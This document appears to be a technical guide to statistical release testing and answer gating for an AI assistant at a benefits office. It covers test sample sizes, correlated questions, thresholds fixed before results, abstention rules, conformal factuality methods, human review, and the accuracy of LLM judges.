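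If a model fails rarely enough, a test with no failures gives almost no information about its failure rate. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public collection called AdvBench. A model that gives harmful output 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. A model with half that rate would pass 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur compares eight test suites against these limits and concludes that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

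Harder tests can help more than longer ones. Suppose a test procedure provokes a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one clean run then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the comparison of those two models. The office could write questions about the benefits that have unusual deadlines, where an assistant that has not learned the rules correctly would probably fail. But the error rate on these questions would not measure the rate that claimants experience, so the office would still need a sample of ordinary questions to test its 2% limit.

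### Related questions

The binomial calculation assumes that the answers are marked correctly and are independent of each other. Suppose the office writes five versions of a question about each of 77 rules, 385 questions in total. If the assistant gets either all five versions right or all five wrong for each rule, the test has only 77 independent cases. Even a perfect score would then support only the claim that at most 3.8% of answers are wrong.

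Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how large this effect can be. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Precision improves only with the square root of sample size, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports in its full title that a correction for grouping "killed" its own result on planted defects.

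The safest remedy is to use one question per rule or claimant. Where that is impractical, the software library *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of questions. This fails when a test has no errors, because every resample would also have none. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouping also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every size they tried. A cruder method is to count each equal-sized group as one case and mark it wrong if any answer in it is wrong. This overstates the error rate but still controls the risk of a false pass.

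Asking the same question several times creates the same problem, because it measures how consistent the assistant is on that question but gives no information about other questions. In an example where difficulty varies evenly across questions, Miller shows that repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

### Unrepresentative questions

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the specific questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the test questions without differing significantly on the wider population. A release decision depends on accuracy on the wider population, and the binomial calculation applies to that accuracy only if the test questions are a random sample of that population.

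Suppose 20% of claimants' questions are about appeals but only 5% of the test questions are. The assistant is wrong on 10% of appeal questions and 0.5% of the rest. Its true error rate is 2.4%, above the limit, but its expected error rate on the test is only about 1%. The assistant would pass the 386-question test about half the time, but less than 2% of the time if the questions were representative. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not correct the underestimate.

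NAAIMES advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as practical, and to keep test questions private so that developers cannot train a system on them. The office could draw its questions at random from recent calls and emails, including badly worded ones. But claimants may ask an assistant different questions than they ask a person, so a small supervised trial would give a better sample.

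### Thresholds chosen after the results

Suppose the assistant makes six errors in 386 answers and fails the test, which allowed three. The result still supports the claim that at most 3.1% of its answers are wrong, so a manager proposes a limit of 3.1%, which is below the break-even rate. The claim is statistically valid, but a gate cannot block a release if the team chooses the limit after seeing the result.

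Changing what counts as an error does more damage. If the team decides after seeing the six wrong answers that three were not material, the assistant passes the original test, but the 5% risk of a false pass no longer holds. Lonkar therefore requires testers to fix limits, severity classes and tolerances before they see the results. A system that misses the limits does not qualify, and nobody may relax them to make it pass.

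Teams sometimes discover from early outputs that their marking rules are unclear. NAAIMES allows evaluators to refine the rules but asks them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The office should make and document any such changes using practice questions, then finalize the rules and run the real test on questions that neither the assistant nor its developers have seen.

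### Repeated attempts

An assistant whose true error rate is exactly 2% has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the team runs ten independent tests and launches after any pass, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is the same if the team instead tests ten slightly different versions that all have this error rate. Reusing one set of questions does not solve the problem, because the team can fix the errors it has seen without improving the assistant on other questions.

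*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep at most one candidate per round. Its method divides a fixed total risk of error among the rounds. The office could allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving the risk for each later attempt. The total would never exceed 5%, however many attempts it made. A test that allows no errors would need 183 questions the first time, 217 the second and 252 the third. Each retry would therefore need a fresh set of questions, about 35 more than the last.

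Checking results during a test is another way of making repeated attempts, because a team that looks after every 50 answers and stops when the results look good has many chances to pass by luck. *CELEUS* (2026) addresses this with an e-process, a running score of the evidence that has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the system is too poor to release.

A simple e-process for the benefits office would be a score that starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each wrong answer divides it by four. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at 2%. The assistant passes when the score reaches 20, which takes 198 right answers if there are no errors and about 91 more for each error. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would need about 370 questions on average, and would eventually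 pass if the office kept testing. The office can check the score as often as it likes, or stop at any point, without raising the risk of a false pass above 5%.

Wang and colleagues used related methods in six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own instructions. Their procedure reached a correct verdict in every round, using an average of 19.4% of the available scores. The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks in each round, so it does not show that the chosen version will do equally well on new questions.

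An organisation that tests several systems side by side must also count all its comparisons. *evalci* adjusts for every comparison it runs, including those the user might prefer not to report.

### One average or a separate floor for each kind of question

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one type of question. Suppose 5% of claimants' questions are about appeal deadlines, and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong but only 0.5% of everything else. Its overall error rate is about 1.5%, which meets the 2% limit. But each month, 100 of the 500 people who ask about an appeal deadline would receive a materially wrong answer.

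Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, even one that gives important questions more weight, one system can score higher than another overall while doing worse on a critical measure. For example, if appeal deadlines carry 10% of the weight, a system that gets them all wrong and everything else right scores 90%, while a system that is right 80% of the time on everything scores 80%. Lonkar would use averages only to rank systems that have already met every separate requirement.

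A floor is a minimum accuracy, or equivalently a maximum error rate, for one kind of question. Maiorano's five thresholds apply to different qualities, not to different kinds of question. Wang and colleagues do set a separate requirement for each group of tasks, and a new version must meet all of them. For example, it might have to improve on the tasks it was meant to fix without getting worse on the others.

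Floors do not increase the risk of a false pass. A system that violates a floor can be approved only if it passes the test for that floor, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But an organisation needs stricter tests if it wants to publish an upper limit for every kind of question and be 95% confident that all the limits hold at once. Lonkar suggests dividing the 5% risk among the tests, which is known as the Bonferroni correction.

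Setting a floor for each kind of question causes more false blocks. If the office divided its questions into five kinds and ran the 386-question test on each, it would have to mark 1,930 answers. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% on every kind would pass all five tests about half the time. With 149-question tests, it would pass all five 2% of the time.

The office could reduce this burden by setting strict limits only where errors do most harm. It might keep the 2% limit for appeals and allow an error rate of up to 5% for each of the other four kinds of question, with at most one error in 93 questions of each kind. That plan needs 758 marked answers, and the same assistant would pass about 62% of the time. The office would still need its overall 2% limit, with each kind weighted by how often claimants ask about it, because an assistant could otherwise pass with an error rate of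 almost 5% across most of the questions claimants ask.

Some kinds of question will be too rare to test. Even a 5% error limit takes 59 error-free answers to test, and the office may not have received 59 questions about an obscure benefit in several years. The office could exclude such questions from the assistant's scope and send them to a caseworker.

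## Statistical theory: deciding which answers to send, withhold or pass to a person

If the benefits office excludes an obscure benefit from the assistant's scope, caseworkers receive every question about it, including those the assistant would have answered correctly. An answer gate can be more selective because it checks each answer's confidence score.

### Confidence scores and coverage

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Another is to show the model its own answer in a fresh chat, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the score. Software can also generate several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree, since invented details tend to vary from one attempt to the next. In a RAG system, a small separate model can check whether the retrieved document supports the answer.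 *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such checkers matched or outperformed scores from LLMs, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

A score is useful only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found mostly weak correlations between models' confidence and their accuracy. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gate that used ChatGPT-5's confidence would withhold right and wrong answers almost at random.

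Suppose the benefits office finds that 5% of its assistant's answers are materially wrong, above the office's 2% limit, but that the assistant's confidence score helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This table shows the results for a month of 10,000 questions at five confidence thresholds, from loosest to strictest.

| Answers sent | Wrong answers sent | Error rate among sent answers | Right answers held back |
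|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 700 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% | 1,580 |
| 7,000 | 50 | 0.7% | 2,550 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 4,520 |

Each step down the table lowers both coverage and the error rate, but the later steps hold back more correct answers for each error they stop. Holding back the least certain 1,000 answers stops 300 errors. Going from 8,000 sent answers to 5,000 stops only 60 more errors and holds back another 2,940 correct answers. If the score were uninformative, the error rate would be about 5% in every row.

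### The confidence rule

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that ties the threshold to the cost of an error. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0. If the model's probability of being correct is p, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so the model should answer only when its confidence p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

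The principle is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to the ratio

(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

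Answering has a lower expected loss than rejecting when the probability of error is below this ratio. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the ratio is 1 − t, so the two rules are the same.

With the benefits office's figures of £4 saved by a right answer and £100 lost by a wrong one, the ratio is 4/104, or 3.8%, so the office should send an answer only if it is more than 96.2% likely to be right. The break-even error rate for the whole system is also 3.8%, but applying the limit to each answer gives a much better result. Sending all 10,000 answers would lose £12,000 a month. Sending only the 8,000 most certain would gain £23,680, assuming that caseworkers answer the rest correctly. The least certain 1,000 of those 8,000 contain 30 errors (3%) and still add £880. The next 1,000 contain 120 errors (12%) and would lose £8,480.

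Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. However, the gate only has to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

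### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy scoring is the confidence rule with t = 0, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so it is always better to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how ranking models by accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

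An organisation can make the same mistake in its own release test. If the benefits office counted every withheld answer as a failure, its developers could improve the result by loosening the answer gate. The office should instead record the error rate among sent answers and the coverage separately.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple answer gate on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and checked whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first one; otherwise it abstained. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The gate lowered the accuracy of all four models, but raised their scores when each wrong answer was penalized one point. About a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave after the check were still wrong, presumably because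 a model can make the same mistake twice.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues suggest giving the model the scoring rule so that it can determine when to abstain. All four models in their experiment abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored less than the zero they would have scored by never answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points.

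Smaller models respond even less to a stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, an added instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

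A model can also use its confidence but give it too little weight. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in Gemma 27B, a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the instructed threshold.

It is therefore safer to apply the threshold in separate software. Moon did this by using questions with known answers to convert the models' yes-or-no judgements of their own answers into probabilities. The software then released an answer only if its probability was above the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those were right. Without the conversion, one model at a threshold of 0.75 did far worse than never answering. With a conversion based on 100 marked questions it still did slightly worse than never answering, and with 200 it did slightly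 better.

### Choosing a threshold on a calibration set

An organisation that has an error limit, but no trustworthy probabilities, can choose its threshold by experiment. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that needs only a score that tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. It has five steps:

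1. Collect questions with known correct answers, the calibration set. Run the assistant on them, score each answer's confidence and mark it right or wrong.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the marks.
3. For each threshold, count the answers it would send and how many of those are wrong.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among sent answers. If there are K thresholds and the organisation accepts a total risk δ of being misled, each bound uses a risk of δ/K.
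5. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, report that the limit is unattainable.

Suppose the benefits office wants at most 2% errors among the answers it sends directly, accepts a 5% risk of being misled, and tries the five thresholds in the table above. Split evenly across five thresholds, that risk means each bound must hold with 99% confidence. The office marks 1,000 answers and finds errors in the same proportions as the table. The threshold that sends 700 answers lets through five errors, with an upper bound of 1.9%. The threshold that sends 800 lets through eight, with an upper bound of 2.2%. The office must choose the stricter threshold, although the looser one's observed error rate is only 1%.

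With 2,000 marked answers in the same proportions, the looser threshold's bound falls to 1.7%, and the office can use that threshold. At six minutes per answer, the extra marking takes 100 hours. The looser threshold lets the assistant send 1,000 more answers a month. This saves caseworkers about 100 hours of checking a month, so the office recovers the time spent on extra marking in about a month.

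The choice of formula for the bound also affects how many answers are needed. Dong and Shinnou compare the exact binomial bound with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where γ is the accepted probability that the bound fails and n is the number of sent answers. To support a 2% limit at 95% confidence with no observed errors, the simpler bound requires 3,745 sent answers, while the exact bound requires 149.

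The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and future questions come from the same population and differ only by chance. The model and its settings must also stay the same. The proof assumes that the questions are independent, so including several versions of one question causes the same problem here as in a release test.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They scored confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. They split each dataset in half at random, chose a threshold on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 100 times. These are some of the results for an error limit of 5%, using the exact bound.

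| Dataset and model | Error rate without a gate | Error rate among sent answers | Coverage | Runs with no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 of 100 |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 of 100 |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 of 100 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 of 100 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 of 100 |
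| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 of 100 |

The gate usually kept errors below the limit, but it greatly reduced coverage, the share of answers sent. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B would have answered 83% of questions correctly, but the gate sent only 66% of its answers. With an error limit of 10%, coverage rose to 87%. The most accurate model did not always have the highest coverage. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B, but the gate could send more of its answers, so its confidence score must have separated right from wrong answers better.

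The Vicuna-13B row shows a weakness in the guarantee. The method has a high probability of either finding a threshold that meets the limit or finding no usable threshold, so runs that find nothing count as successes. In the 14 runs that did find a threshold for Vicuna-13B, the average error rate was 5.5%, above the limit. An organisation that only just finds a usable threshold, after several failed attempts, should be suspicious of it.

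The experiments also departed from the proof, which requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides the risk among them. The published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, applies the full risk δ each time, and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as "fixed-sequence testing", which tries thresholds in a set order and doesn't need to divide the risk. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. The benefits office should fix its thresholds in advance and divide the risk among them, as the proof requires.

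Software marked the TriviaQA answers, counting one as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. A wrong deadline can be worded almost identically to the right one, so the office would need caseworkers to mark its calibration set.

### Removing doubtful claims

An earlier method keeps the answer but deletes its least certain parts. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted it from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use past cases to put a guaranteed margin around a new prediction.

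The system uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. One version of this score counts how many of five alternative answers contain the same claim. For each calibration question, people mark the claims as right or wrong, and the system finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is right and stays right at all stricter thresholds. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest. If the target is for a share 1 − α of answers to be free of false claims, it picks the threshold in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. It then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen threshold and joins the rest into a paragraph.

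With 25 calibration questions and a target of 80%, the position is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. If the new question comes from the same population, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 places in the order. It therefore has a 21/26 chance, or about 81%, of being no higher than the chosen threshold. When it is no higher, every claim left in the answer is right.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method with GPT-4 on 50 inputs from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about 10% of the claims.

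The guaranteed 80% is an average over many possible calibration sets and new questions, so a single calibration set may give a higher or lower share. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 inputs in half, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because the halves were small. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee is stronger in this respect because it limits the chance that the particular threshold an organisation uses is too loose.

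Deleting claims also cannot add missing information, and it can create harmful omissions. Suppose the assistant correctly writes that claimants have three months to appeal, but only one month for a particular benefit. If the gate deletes the exception because its score is low, the remaining sentence is true in general but wrong for anyone who receives that benefit. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with a related problem in step-by-step reasoning, where a step may make no sense without an earlier one. It filters claims so that those left are coherent as well as correct.

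The gate can delete every claim in an answer, and under Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee the empty answer still counts as correct because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues applied the method to RAG systems and found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They recommend also measuring how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. For the benefits office, withholding the whole answer would often be safer than sending an edited one, because the claimant would know to ask someone.

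### What the guarantees cover

These guarantees hold on average over questions like those in the calibration set, so a particular claimant's chance of a right answer may be below 98%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) notes that exact guarantees for each case are impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

These guarantees also do not protect each group of users, since a low overall error rate can hide a high one on appeals, just as in a release test. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* does this for groups such as areas of medicine, so that the promised rate holds on average within each one. *Conditional Factuality Control* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question, and reports better reliability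 for subgroups. Both methods need enough calibration questions of each kind, and neither helps a group that nobody has defined.

A change in the population can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 10% of the answers it sends about appeals and 0.5% of the rest. If appeals grew from 5% to 15% of the answers sent, the overall error rate would rise from about 1% to nearly 2%. The office would see no warning in its confidence scores. New benefit rules, an updated model or a different document search could have a larger effect, because they change the error rates themselves.

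Moon found such a failure when he set the conversion from scores to probabilities on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, whose questions range from famous to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the gate answered 29% of questions and did worse than never answering. When the conversion was set on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the gate was too cautious. Chen and colleagues also found that conformal factuality lost its guarantee when the questions changed or when the retrieved text contained distracting material. The office should therefore draw its calibration questions from recent use, keep marking a random sample of sent answers, and recalibrate after any change to the rules or the system.

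### Errors left after human review

The calibrated threshold limits errors only among answers that the gate sends directly. If the remaining answers go to reviewers, some of their errors reach users too. Let q be the share of answers that the gate sends directly, e₁ their error rate, e₂ the error rate among answers that go to reviewers, and r the reviewers' catch rate. The share of all answers that are still wrong after review is

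q × e₁ + (1 − q) × e₂ × (1 − r)

The benefits office sends 8,000 of 10,000 answers without caseworker review, and 1% of them (80) are wrong. The other 2,000 go to caseworkers, and 21% of them (420) are wrong. If the caseworkers catch 60% of these errors, 168 remain, for a total of 248. The 2% limit allows only 200, so the caseworkers can miss at most 120 of the 420 errors, which requires a catch rate of about 71%.

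Sending more answers to the same reviewers hardly helps. If the office tightened the gate so that only 5,000 answers went straight out, 20 errors would go out unreviewed and reviewers would miss 192 of the other 480, leaving 212 in total. Even if they reviewed all 10,000 answers, they would miss 200 of the 500 errors and only just meet the limit. No gate can bring the final error rate below the assistant's original rate multiplied by 1 − r if the catch rate stays the same and every question gets an answer. To get below that rate, the office would have to improve the assistant or the reviewing, or leave some questions unanswered.

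The required catch rate is also uncertain, because the 1% error rate among sent answers is an estimate. The calibration set of 2,000 answers supports only the claim that this rate is at most 1.7%. At that rate, about 140 errors would be sent without review, and caseworkers would have to catch about 86% of the errors they review. They must also avoid introducing errors, since wrongly changing 1% of the 1,580 correct answers they review would add about 16.

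Caseworkers could instead answer the 2,000 held questions themselves, without seeing the assistant's drafts. If they were wrong 5% of the time, like the staff on the telephone line, they would make 100 errors, bringing the total to 180, within the limit. Reviewers working from drafts would have to catch 76% of the errors to match this. The caseworkers' error rate could be higher than 5%, since questions that are hard for the assistant may be hard for them too, and writing an answer probably takes longer than checking one. But the office should not assume that a person with a draft makes fewer errors than a person without one. Controlled experiments on reviewers can test that assumption and measure the catch rate.

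## Experiments on automated judges and the release gates built on them

The calculations so far assume that every answer is marked correctly. Human marking is slow and costs far more than using an LLM judge, so developers now use LLM judges to score most large tests. But these judges also make mistakes, which distort the measured error rate.

### Correcting the measured error rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags. Its specificity is the share of right answers it leaves unflagged. Suppose the benefits office uses a judge with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 2% of the assistant's 10,000 answers are materially wrong. The judge flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 490 of the 9,800 right ones. The flagged rate is 6.3%, about three times the true error rate, and only 22% of the flagged answers are wrong. Even a perfect assistant would have 5% of its answers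 flagged and fail the office's 2% limit.

A lenient judge can understate an assistant's error rate. If the assistant is wrong 4% of the time, a judge with 40% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would flag only about 2.1% of its answers.

If the office knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true error rate:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

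For example, if the judge with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of answers, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.65, or about 4.6%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested it in simulations with a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy instead of error, so their "sensitivity" refers to right answers and their "specificity" to wrong ones.

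The correction requires good estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which people must produce by marking answers. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers, and caseworkers estimate its sensitivity from 50 wrong answers and its specificity from 200 right ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval for the true error rate of about 0% to 9%. With 2,000 right answers, the interval narrows to 2.8% to 6.5%. But marking those 2,000 would take 200 hours, five times as long as marking the 386-question test without a judge.

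Lee and colleagues also calculated how accurate a judge must be for its corrected results to be more precise than those from people marking the same number of test answers. At a true error rate of 2%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above about 98%. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

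Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a method called PPI++ was usually more reliable. It takes the error rate that people find in a marked sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of answers in the full test than in the sample. The adjustment is small if the judge is weak, so a bad judge does little damage. However, when errors are rare, even a mediocre judge brings little benefit. At a 2% error rate, the office's judge could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most about 14%, saving roughly a seventh of the human marking. If 30% of answers were wrong, the reduction could reach 48%. LLM judges are therefore much better suited to early development, when errors are common, than to confirming that a nearly finished system meets a strict limit.

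The correction can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film dataset with only three labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Using one set of marked answers to correct the scores of two models is also risky, because a judge may spot one model's mistakes more easily than the other's. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and a shared correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The same kind of error could occur if a gate reuses figures for its judge that were measured on the old version of a system, so the office should have caseworkers mark some answers from each new version.

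### How accurate judges are

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports one of the best results for judges deciding whether sources support the claims in AI search answers. Gemini-3 Flash caught all 46 claims that a human annotator had marked as unsupported. Each of the three judges tested also wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims. At the other extreme, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that GPT judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in a mental-health chatbot's replies. OpenAI's o3 caught every omission, but only 18.6% of the replies it flagged contained an omission.

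Much of this variation probably depends on whether the judge has something to check the answer against. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, working with a reference answer, agreed with each of two human annotators on 95–96% of cases, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gave small judges retrieved documents, and one judge's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects rose from 44% to 88%.

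The clearest evidence comes from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct records of AI agents working with patient data, planting one error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges assessed the faulty and correct records separately. Ghafouri scored each judge by subtracting the share of correct records it flagged from the share of faulty records it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. This score equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula.

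When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged only 7% of the correct records, and the difference rose to 0.81 for errors that left the final answer unchanged. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve overall performance and made the judges worse at noticing misreported clinical values. A judge for the benefits office should therefore see the rules that the assistant retrieved, and preferably a caseworker's answer as well.

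Planting errors also makes measuring sensitivity less work. At a 2% error rate, caseworkers would have to mark about 2,500 answers to find 50 wrong ones, but they could create 50 in an afternoon by changing deadlines and deleting exceptions. The assistant's real errors might be harder to spot, so this method could overestimate sensitivity.

High overall agreement with people does not show that a judge can detect errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and human markers assessed 105 responses on whether a description was accurate. The judge marked every response as accurate, so it agreed with the human markers on 102 but missed all three inaccurate ones.

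Automated judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one scoring model made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three LLM judges repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

All these comparisons treat human marks as correct, which is reasonable for an appeal deadline but less so for the clarity of an explanation. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three benchmarks of writing about software and of code readability. On nearly half the descriptions of code changes, six human raters' scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The best automated judges from the original studies agreed with the human raters less closely than one human rater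 agreed with the rest. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge.

### AGO AI Quality Gate

An IT consultancy uses *AGO AI Quality Gate* to assess its clients' RAG systems. The gate combines fixed rules, such as whether the answer cites the expected document, with an LLM judge that scores how well the retrieved text supports the answer. Its four possible outcomes are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. One blocked case blocks the whole version, and one doubtful or unmeasured case sends it to a person, so a version can go forward without review only if every case passes.

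This makes automatic approval unlikely if the judge's scores count toward the decision. If a judge failed 5% of good answers, a flawless system tested on 100 cases would have a 0.6% chance of avoiding review. Operators can avoid this by recording the judge's scores without counting them, but they then lose the protection those scores provide.

If the judge returns text instead of a number, or a score well outside the range from 0 to 1, the gate software records an error and sends the case to a person. Converting the output to 0 or 1 would make the error look like a very bad or a perfect answer. The results also include checks that time out.

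Before a judge's scores can influence a decision for a new client, two people must independently mark a set of test cases and resolve their disagreements. The minimum is 30 cases for a rough check and 100 for a release decision, with at least 30% in the rarer class. Changing the judge model requires a new validation. Validating the judge for each client is much better than trusting it because it worked elsewhere, but 100 cases cannot show that it is accurate enough for a strict error limit. If 70 of the cases were right answers and the judge passed them all, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.2%, twice the office's limit on errors.

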